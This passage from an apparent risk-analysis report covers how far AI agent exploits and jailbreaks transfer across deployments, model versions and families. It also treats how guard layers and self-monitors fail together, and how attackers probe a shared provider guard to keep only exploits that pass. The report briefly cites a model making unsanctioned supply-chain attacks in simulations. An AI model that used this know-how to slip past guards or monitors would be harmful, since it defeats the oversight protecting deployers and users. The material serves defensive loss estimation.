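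Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent with no safeguards and found that a few sessions caused most of the financial loss. The average loss was $1,775 per session, but one session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, about 210 times the average. The worst 1% of sessions lost about $166,000 each on average and together accounted for roughly 94% of all the money lost. They chose the inputs for illustration, including irreversible transfers with a typical size of $80,000 and attacks that worsen several factors at once, so the simulation can't establish how concentrated real losses are. It also compares sessions of only one agent and leaves out the differences between owners in a fleet.

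Data on real tools support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Stein matched action tools to occupations and measured the stakes using a US survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Most tools matched medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems, but finance had more high-stakes tools than the general pattern predicted. The number of public servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of the servers in the study. Even in high-stakes occupations, tools often handle the safer tasks. For example, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

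A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 deployments shows what this does to a damage estimate.

| Type of deployment | Number | Loss if compromised | Combined potential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and drafting tools | 9,000 | $100 | $0.9 million |
| Mail assistants | 950 | $20,000 | $19 million |
| Payment agents | 50 | $5 million | $250 million |

The payment agents make up 0.5% of the fleet but account for 93% of the potential loss. If an exploit compromises 100 deployments at random, the expected loss is about $2.7 million, but the actual loss is unlikely to be close to that. There is a 60% chance that the 100 include no payment agent, in which case the loss is around $200,000. Otherwise it is at least $5 million. Knowing only that 100 deployments were compromised is not enough to tell which case occurred.

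An attacker who wants money will look for the payment agents, while one who wants attention may prefer the chatbots because there are so many of them. It makes sense to estimate losses for the small, highly privileged group one deployment at a time and use averages for the rest. A 20% error in the number of chatbots would change the potential loss by less than $200,000, whereas missing a single payment agent would change it by $5 million.

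### Least privilege

Security engineers' standard answer is to give each agent only the permissions its task requires. This principle, called least privilege, limits the damage from exploits that succeed. If the owners in the hypothetical fleet capped each payment agent's possible loss at $50,000, the potential loss would fall from about $270 million to $22 million, even though the exploit would compromise just as many deployments.

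Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of data theft between 2023 and 2025. He says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data could leave. With that channel closed, the model would still have followed the malicious instruction. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the trifecta as a design weakness that owners should control before they look for insurance.

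Nagaraj and Lee make the stronger claim that only removing an agent's ability to cause irreversible harm prevents it. In their simulation, review alone still let through about 6.6 irreversible transfers per 10,000 sessions, which would mean about 660 for a service with a million sessions a year. But their formal proof that nothing can substitute for prevention assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible action. That assumption fails where a person has to approve each payment before the money leaves. Such approval is imperfect, but it can reduce irreversible losses.

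Restricting an agent's permissions also makes it less useful. A mail assistant that can't read mail from strangers or send replies is safe but nearly useless. Narrow tools are fairly easy to restrict. An owner can cap a payment tool at a fixed amount, for example. Stein notes that a browser is harder to restrict, since the same clicks can download a necessary file or malware. Users can also undo a vendor's restrictions by adding their own tools. Habits are moving towards less supervision as well. Willison noted in 2026 that auto mode had become the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for three of its subscription plans.

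Least privilege also does little to stop jailbreaks that produce dangerous information, since those need no tools. It doesn't change the transfer rate either, so if a software update restores a deployment's payment tool, an attacker can use the old exploit against it the same day.

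## Does an exploit that works on one deployment work on the others?

Demonstrating an exploit on one email assistant shows only that it works there. To estimate the transfer rate t, an analyst has to know how often the same exploit works under other conditions. Four conditions can change between uses, and each needs its own test.

| What changes | Example | Use in a damage estimate |
|---|---|---|
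| The request | A jailbreak for one forbidden topic, tried on another topic | Shows how much harm one jailbreak allows |
| The system prompt and task | The estate agents' email assistant, then the dentists' | Gives t for deployments on the same version of the model |
| The version or derivative | The newest release, then an older one or a fine-tuned copy | Gives t for the rest of the fleet |
| The model family | Claude, then Gemini | Shows whether the damage extends beyond the fleet |

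An exploit can still work after one of these changes and fail after another. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tuned images to make vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, comply with harmful requests. An image that worked on one model worked for a wide range of requests but had little or no effect on almost any other model. Researchers call such an attack "universal" even though it rarely transfers between models, so a reader has to check which of the four changes the word covers.

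Most published tests change the request or the model family, probably because these are easiest to change. Anyone can download a list of harmful requests and rent access to dozens of models, but companies seldom publish their system prompts. An estimate of damage across a fleet depends mainly on the other two changes.

### Changing only the system prompt

Few experiments hold the model and the attack fixed and vary only the system prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran one in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, using seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used three published attack methods to write prompts for 50 harmful requests, with each model in its default set-up. They then sent the same prompts to the same model under five other system prompts, which gave it personalities such as conscientious or extraverted and were unrelated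 to safety. They turned off random sampling so that only the system prompt could change the result.

For one of the three methods, the attack succeeded on these percentages of requests:

| Model | Default set-up | Lowest of the five personalities | Highest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 10 | 58 |
| Llama-2-13B | 14 | 6 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88 | 72 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 38 | 86 |
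| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 90 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 94 | 98 |

The success rate on the default set-up can be too low or too high an estimate for other deployments. A tester who tried only the default set-up would put t at 2% for Llama-2-7B, but the average over the five personalities is 28%. On Llama-3.1-8B, one personality cut the success rate from 90% to 38%, and the success rate of a different attack method fell from 54% to as little as 2%. The system prompt mattered least on the five models with a default rate of 88% or more, where the average over the personalities was still between 66% and 97%.

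No personality was safe or unsafe in general. The conscientious one raised one attack method's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points and left another's unchanged. Without an attack, no harmful request succeeded under any of the system prompts.

Park and colleagues also tried 15 everyday role prompts that people had shared online. The default rate in this test was 14%. It rose to 64% when the prompt made the model a philosophy tutor and fell to 4% when it made the model a performance engineer. Small differences in wording also changed the rate. One personality prompt had a success rate of 6% as originally written and an average of 18% across ten paraphrases.

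Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested many more system prompts. They had a language model write 100 for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and ran the same 2,622 attack prompts under each. The success rate ranged from 22% to 80% across the system prompts. These rates may be too high, because one of the study's two judges counts almost any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but inflation alone wouldn't explain such a wide range.

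All of these models are small, and those in the first experiment date from 2023 and 2024. A one-line personality is also very different from the instructions, tools and customer data in a real product. We can conclude that the system prompt can change t a great deal, but we can't estimate t for a current commercial model from these results.

Both experiments report a success rate for each system prompt, averaged over many attacks. To estimate damage across a fleet, we need the share of system prompts on which a single attack works. The averages agree, but they are consistent with very different outcomes. Suppose attacks reach 1,000 deployments and succeed 30% of the time. Each attack might work on a different 30% of the deployments, in which case any exploit compromises about 300. Or 30% of attacks might work on all 1,000 and the rest on none.

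*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) comes closer to real agents. Its benchmark has ten applications, each with two variants: one has minimal security instructions in the system prompt, and the other has a more elaborate prompt. But the elaborate variant may also include more harmless data for the model to read, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the system prompt. The share of one model's deployments that the same exploit compromises is probably the most important input to the damage estimate, and it remains poorly measured.

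### One attack across many tasks

Public competitions give some indirect evidence, because their scenarios resemble separate deployments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Each scenario had its own system prompt, tools and rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk who could look up 100 patients but was allowed to discuss only the current user's records. In another, it sold insulin under a legal price cap.

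Most of the successful attacks were specific to one scenario and one model, but a minority worked widely with only small changes. One template, in which only the harmful task differed, caused rule violations in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on each of Llama 3.3 70B and Command-R. These percentages are the competition's closest measure of how often an exploit transfers across one model's deployments. However, the researchers singled out this attack because it was so general, and the models' developers have since replaced them.

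Dziemian and colleagues found something similar in the later competition on indirect prompt injection. They grouped successful attacks by similarity of wording, and the largest group contained 63 near-identical attacks, all from one participant, that covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Those scenarios and models make 189 combinations, so the 63 successes cover at most a third of them. The count doesn't show how the template would have done on the rest, so 21 of 41 scenarios can't be used as a transfer rate of one half.

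### Tests on live products

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) tested seven kinds of attack on 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. Together they are close to a real fleet. Role-play attacks had a success rate of 96.5% and attempts to extract the system prompt had a success rate of 92.9%, while 31.4% of the custom GPTs failed the jailbreak tests. Within one fleet, an exploit might compromise about a third of the deployments it reaches or nearly all of them, depending on the kind of attack.

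Some of the weakness came from the underlying models, since uncustomised ChatGPT running GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was also vulnerable to role-play. According to the study, 95% of the custom GPTs lacked adequate defences, so professionally built products might be harder to exploit.

Products from different companies were also vulnerable. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* describes manual tests of 17 popular products by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, with results as of November 2024. The team applied eight attack strategies to eight goals, wrote five prompts for each strategy and replayed each prompt five times. It jailbroke all 17 products in some way, although it had expected them to add strong protection on top of their models' own.

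The rates again depended heavily on the attack. The most effective strategy succeeded in 52% to 74% of attempts, depending on the goal. An older strategy that had once worked well succeeded in only 7.5% to 9.2%, and a known method for extracting training data still worked on only one product. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. It also anonymised the products, so nobody outside the company can check whether those that share a model were vulnerable to the same prompts.

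Another drawback of tests on live products is that the guard layers are switched on, so the results measure t × g instead of t alone. The same will apply to a newer contest that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions, a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injections against production agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

### Newer versions and fine-tuned copies

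To build a language model, developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection of documents (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones (post-training). A new version may keep the old base model and change only the post-training, or it may start from a new base model.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much this matters. They took 75 base models with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of training data. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. They counted a jailbreak as reliable on a model if it worked in at least 18 of the 20 attempts.

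| What two models have in common | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.98 | 75% |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.81 | 61% |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.78 | 59% |

Sharing a base model affects whether an exploit transfers far more than sharing training data does. If an update keeps the same base model, most exploits should still work unless the developer trains against them. A new base model should stop more of them. Outsiders often don't know whether an update changes the base model.

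The strict threshold partly explains why the figure is only 75% when the correlation is 0.98. A jailbreak with a true success rate of exactly 90% reaches 18 successes out of 20 only about two times in three. A jailbreak could therefore fall below the threshold on the second model even if it is just as dangerous there.

Real updates change more than the order of the training examples. Developers often add examples of recent attacks, so fewer exploits survive. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this difference arises because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

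Image attacks transfer much less reliably. Schaeffer and colleagues used four models that started from identical parts and had overlapping training data. An image tuned on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Between two models that differed only in whether they were trained in one stage or two, the image didn't transfer at all. Its effect also faded as a single model was trained further. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, close to the 30% the model scored without an attack.

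These results suggest that fine-tuning could protect a deployment against an exploit that depends on precise details of the original weights. They are much weaker evidence that it would protect against exploits written in ordinary language, which seem to depend less on those details.

### Other model families

An exploit that crosses to other families does damage beyond the fleet. It also reduces the effective number of independent models in the market.

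In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten well-defended models were the most likely to work on others. The team tried up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario on 15 models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5.

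*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reported the same asymmetry a year earlier and found that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. An exploit found on the best-protected model is therefore the most worrying, but also the hardest to find. The size of the effect is uncertain because 44 attacks are a small sample. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Gray Swan has repeated the injection contest several times during 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*, so newer models have faced similar tests.

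Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one model will transfer to another. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by averaging the harmfulness scores of the ten answers. On a second model, they counted the jailbreak as successful if the most harmful of the ten answers scored at least half the maximum.

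The researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models were. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, and prompts it processes similarly have similar lists. For each prompt, the researchers found the 100 others with the most similar lists in each model and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. They then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, across 380 pairings.

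The prediction was good for every pair of very similar models and varied for dissimilar ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the prediction improved fairly steadily with similarity. To test whether similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, the researchers trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless prompts. The imitators became more similar to the originals, and jailbreaks that worked on an imitator then worked more often on the original. Attackers may therefore be able to use a distilled model to find jailbreaks for the original, but a fleet estimate usually needs to know how often jailbreaks transfer from the original to its imitators.

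The score that Angell and colleagues report measures ranking, meaning whether the strongest jailbreaks on one model tend to be those that succeed on another. It could stay high even if every jailbreak were half as strong on the second model. Similarity can help an analyst decide which models to treat as one fleet, but it doesn't give a value for t.

The image experiments gave a different result, perhaps because they used a very different kind of attack. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked more than 40 vision-language models and found almost no transfer, even between models that shared a language model or an image-reading component. Images that beat eight models at once still failed on models outside the group. The 33 jailbreak strategies were a fixed set that nobody had tuned to any of the 20 models. Each image, however, was adjusted thousands of times to fit the attacked model's own weights,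 so it may exploit accidental features of one training run.

That can't be the full explanation, because Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a text attack that researchers had tuned on open models and that still worked on commercial ones, though they note conflicting evidence about it. They suggest that models may process images and text in fundamentally different ways. They also found that an image tuned on eight models very closely related to a target model worked almost fully on the target, and they stress that their failures don't prove transferable images impossible. A sensible damage estimate would use a separate transfer rate for each type of exploit.

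### Repeated attempts

Most models generate text partly at random, so an exploit that fails once may work on the next try. If each try has a 2% chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Independence is a strong assumption. An average success rate of 2% per try could also mean that a few deployments are very vulnerable and the rest are immune. The four fleets below all have this average.

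| How the 2% arises | Deployments compromised after 100 tries each |
|---|---|
| Every deployment has a 2% chance per try | 87% |
| Half have a 4% chance, half have none | 49% |
| One in ten has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 10% |
| One in 50 always gives way, the rest never do | 2% |

To tell these fleets apart, testers have to repeat the exploit on each deployment and report the results separately. A single total over 100 tries isn't enough. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of a set of unchanged requests. According to a strict judge, 50% of the requests worked at least once. That would happen if half the requests could never work and the rest worked easily, but also if every request had a 0.7% chance per try. Further tries would help the attacker only in the second case.

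The number of tries depends on the attacker's access. A person with an account can repeat a jailbreak until someone blocks the account. A stranger who plants an instruction in an email may get one try, when the assistant reads the message, and each further email raises the risk of discovery. If the attacker tries once on each of 1,000 deployments, with an average success rate of 2%, the expected number of compromised deployments is 20 in all four fleets. A value of t therefore needs to be reported with the number of tries it assumes.

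Published success rates often leave the denominator unclear. In the 2025 competition, 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts come to about 3.4% per attempt. The paper's average success rate is 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. Measured per session, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

An attacker can also vary the exploit instead of repeating it. The organisers of that competition selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after a single attack, depending on the model, and in close to 100% for most models when given ten attacks per scenario. The ten-attack result is a fair estimate for an attacker with a collection of proven attacks for the same task, but it overstates what someone with a single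 exploit could do.

### Why the best of thousands looks better than it is

Researchers and competition organisers report the attacks that worked best. Some of those attacks scored well partly by luck, so their success rate falls when someone tests them again.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 attacks that would each work on 20% of deployments, and tries each one on ten deployments. Each attack will succeed twice on average. The best of the 1,000 will almost always succeed at least six times, and more often than not at least seven. The team might report a transfer rate of 70% for that attack, although it would work on only 20% of the remaining deployments.

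In the injection competition, many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model and scenario. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where reruns did comparatively well, only about half or somewhat more succeeded. The target had not changed, so these failures were due to chance and would occur even between identical deployments.

Retesting the best-scoring exploits on fresh samples removes the luck from their scores. Chang and colleagues used half of each model's answers to pick the most effective tenth of jailbreak prompts, then scored those prompts on the other half. The prompts worked 99% as often on a model with the same base as on the original model, and 93% as often on one with the same data but a different base. These figures are much higher than the 75% and 61% for reliable jailbreaks, partly because they compare average success rather than requiring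 each prompt to pass a threshold.

Choosing the attack that scores best on one model can also favour attacks that suit that model's peculiarities, and retesting on the same model won't reveal this. Among 91 attack templates, the best one for a given model remained the best in 67% of cases when the same base model was given new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A template that loses first place usually still works to some extent on the new model, but an estimate that assumes its top score on every deployment will be too high.

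The choice of judge can also make a weak attack look strong. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time under a stricter judge. Changing only the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

A competent attacker will retest too, and will discard exploits that worked only by luck. The average over thousands of successful attacks may therefore understate t for the exploit he uses, and the best score in a competition may overstate it. To measure t directly, testers would need a few hundred realistic system prompts and tasks for a single model. They would develop exploits on half of them, then run each finished exploit a fixed number of times on the other half with the guard layers switched off. Reporting the share of deployments compromised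 by each exploit would show the typical transfer rate and how much worse the worst exploit could be.

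## Guard layers: when they multiply protection and when they fail together

The last factor in the compromised fraction is the guard pass rate, g. An analyst who assumes guards fail independently will often set g too low, because two guards in one deployment may miss the same attacks, and a guard shared by many deployments may miss an attack in all of them at once.

### Provider, vendor and in-house guards

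Model developers run some guards for all their customers. OpenAI, for instance, has classifiers around GPT-6 Astra that should block unsanctioned cyber activity. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model with these classifiers off, which showed what it attempts without them. Running the same exploits with a guard off and then on would measure g directly.

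A provider guard is largely the same software in every deployment, so an exploit that gets past it at an estate agent's will probably get past it at a dentist's too, although the surrounding text differs and could change the result in a borderline case. Owners who run open-weight models on their own machines have no such guard unless they install one.

A company can also buy a filter from a security vendor. This adds some variety to the fleet, because an exploit that passes one vendor's filter may fail against another's. But all customers of one vendor share its filter's weaknesses, and two vendors may have built their filters on the same model without disclosing it. The effective number from the section on market shares can also be calculated for guards, using each vendor's share of deployments instead of each model's.

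In-house guards belong to one deployment. The estate agents might let their assistant send mail only to addresses on the client list, while the dentists might have a receptionist approve every change to an appointment. An attacker who defeats one of these rules learns little about defeating the other. Only in-house guards add real variety across a fleet, and only if the owners design them separately, because two firms that copy a filter from the same tutorial have the same guard.

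Suppose an exploit would work on 1,000 deployments if they had no guards, and each deployment has a guard that misses 10% of attacks. If the 1,000 guards are designed separately, almost any exploit compromises about 100 deployments. If all the deployments share one provider guard, an exploit compromises nearly all 1,000 when it gets past the guard and almost none otherwise, but the average over many exploits is still 100.

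Sharing a guard can still be the better choice, because a developer can afford better classifiers than a dental practice can, and can repair them for everyone at once. If the provider's guard misses 2% of attacks and home-made guards miss 30%, the average number of compromised deployments, out of 1,000, is 20 with the provider's guard and 300 without it. But the worst case is larger with the shared guard, at 1,000 compromised deployments instead of roughly 300.

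### The beta-factor

Guards within one deployment usually work in sequence, so an attack has to pass all of them. If two guards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. A third such guard would reduce that to 0.1%.

Nuclear engineers ran into the weakness of this calculation with backup equipment. A plant may have two pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood or a repeated maintenance error can disable both. The beta-factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. For two guards that each miss a share q of attacks:

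Joint miss rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The term βq covers attacks that defeat both guards for a shared reason, and the squared term covers coincidences. With q at 10%, the results are:

| β | Both of two guards miss | All of three guards miss | Second guard's miss rate on attacks that passed the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% | 53% |
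| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Even a small β removes most of the benefit of extra layers. When β is 0.1, a third guard lowers the joint miss rate from 1.8% to 1.1%, and adding more guards can't lower it below βq, which is 1%.

The formula assumes that a common cause defeats every guard. Nuclear plant analysts mostly use more detailed versions, in which a cause can disable some components but not others, and they estimate the parameters from records of equipment failures. AI guards have no comparable public record, so an analyst has to try several values of β. An attacker may also deliberately look for a weakness that the guards share, unlike a flood that happens to disable two pumps.

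Guards can fail together even if they share no parts. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for a system that writes code and another that checks it, drawing on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. For two guards, the same formula is:

Joint miss rate = (guard A's average miss rate × guard B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each guard misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are skilful and each guard misses 82% of those. Each guard then misses 10% of attacks overall, but about 6.8% get past both, nearly seven times the 1% expected if the guards were independent. That corresponds to a β of about 0.66, even though neither guard affects the other, because some attacks are harder for both to spot.

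Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the two layers failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the layers fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. The ratio can also be below 1, and it was about 0.25 for the model and its detectors in the email challenge described at the start.

### Programs that people and coding agents wrote separately

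The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. This can make the system far more reliable than any one program if the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with a reference program's.

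The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults that the researchers had analysed all appeared at both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited.

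The experiment covered one small program, and the researchers didn't conclude that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the technique attacked the paper anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a predicted 115.

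Varying the agent or the language helped less than one might hope. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. In the most common mistake, many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

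Redundancy still helped, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote averaged 131 failures, about a third of the average of 387 for a single program. With independent failures, the average for a group would have been about 0.3, a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

This matters for in-house guards because owners can ask a coding agent to write them. If a thousand firms each have an agent write a filter for outgoing mail, many of the filters may have the same hole, even if the firms used different agents and never communicated.

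### Correlated errors between language models

Many guards are language models, so errors shared across models also matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
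| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face after allowing for accuracy and other features. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when their developers and designs differed. Replacing a weak guard with a strong one from another company may therefore add less variety than the change of supplier suggests. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

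*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate on legal questions. When models erred, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Neither 60% nor 87% is a value for β. Two guards that both miss an attack always agree, because missing it means letting it through. To estimate damage, we need to know how often the second guard misses attacks that the first has missed, and quizzes about law or general knowledge can't measure that. They do show that models from separate developers share misconceptions, so it's a poor default to assume that guards fail independently.

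Guards can do better than the poor result of the vote suggests, because a system can block a message when any one guard objects, without waiting for a majority. The closer comparison is that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions in the legal test. But blocking on any single objection also causes more false alarms. Three independent guards that each wrongly block 2% of legitimate messages will together block almost 6%. If staff complain about this, the owner may loosen the settings, which raises every guard's miss rate.

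Even the remaining 1.6% of questions, where no model was right, is far more than independent errors would produce. If 15 independent models were each wrong half the time, all of them would be wrong on only 0.003% of questions. Some of the 1.6% may come from mistakes in the answer key, but the gap is still a reason not to multiply many small miss rates together.

### Why a monitor built on the guarded model is a weak second layer

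The easiest way to add a guard is often to ask the same model to check its own input or output. The monitor then has the same weights and safety training as the model it guards. If it also reads the hostile text, whatever misled the model could also mislead the monitor.

Jailbreak tests give a rough idea of how bad this could be. As the previous section described, Chang and colleagues found that 75% of the jailbreaks that worked reliably on one model also worked reliably on another with the same base. A monitor that missed the same share of the attacks that beat the model would stop only 25% of them. But because a monitor has to recognise an attack rather than resist one, it may do better, especially if it sees only the proposed action and none of the attacker's text.

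Models that judge other models have a related weakness. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked as correct the wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own family. Ghanem argues that the same thing happens in security work, where a model that writes a flawed pattern because it treats the pattern as normal will probably fail to flag it for the same reason. He presents this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured it across the whole process of building, defending and testing software.

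Switching to another vendor's model removes only part of the overlap, because developers train on much of the same public text. Ghanem's stronger remedy is a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule or a formal proof. A payment tool with a $50,000 limit blocks any larger transfer, no matter how persuasive the email was. But such a rule covers only the cases its author foresaw, so it would not stop ten transfers of $49,000 unless it also limited the daily total.

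Human approval can also provide independent judgement, but Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently. An office manager who sees "checked, no threat found" above a payment request is likely to miss much of what the monitor missed.

### How much effort guards add

AISI measures safeguards by how long its own specialists need to break them. In the talk mentioned earlier, Davies says his team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

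Part of the gap exists because the testers broke the older model with a known public attack, so the 10 minutes leave out the work of inventing it. The times also measure the whole system, so they don't separate the effect of the guards from that of the model's own training.

Davies attributes the progress more to targeted investment, including classifiers around the model and extra training, than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, he found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. His team has found attacks and helped developers fix them, working with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained from written rules about permitted content.

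Developers' spending on safeguards still varies widely. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions to measure what an attacker would have to pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They didn't break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but a longer or better-funded attempt might succeed. Skilled testers have repeatedly defeated layered defences.

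The hours and dollars needed to break a guard help estimate how likely somebody is to find an exploit, which the loss formula treats separately. They are much less useful for estimating g. Seven hours of work is a large obstacle for an attacker who wants to break into one mailbox, but he only has to do that work once, and if the same guard protects the whole fleet, the exploit may work on thousands of deployments. If a safeguard costs $300 to break and the attack reaches 1,000 victims, the attacker spends 30 cents per victim.

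### Two scenarios for the guard pass rate

An estimate should therefore report g twice, once assuming the guards fail separately and once assuming a shared guard fails everywhere. Suppose an exploit would work on 1,000 deployments if they had no guards. All 1,000 have a provider guard that misses 10% of attacks, and 400 also have an in-house guard that misses 10%.

| Scenario | Compromised with the provider guard alone (of 600) | Compromised with both guards (of 400) | Total | g |
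|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guards fail separately | 60 | 4 | 64 | 6.4% |
| The provider guard fails everywhere | 600 | 40 | 640 | 64% |

The figure of 40 depends on the in-house guards being as good against this exploit as against any other. If β between the two kinds of guard is 0.5, the in-house guards miss 53% of what gets past the provider guard, so the 40 becomes 210 and the total becomes 810.

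The chance of a shared failure may be much higher than the provider guard's 10% miss rate. At 10%, the average loss is still 64 deployments, because there is a one-in-ten chance of losing 640. But if the provider guard is the same for everyone, an attacker can open an ordinary account, test exploits there and keep only those that pass. The guard's miss rate against the exploit he sends may then be close to 100%, which would make a loss of 640 the likely result. In-house guards are harder to test against, because he usually has to try exploits on the victim's own system, where a failed attempt can give him away.

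## Why per-instance risk estimates understate the aggregate tail

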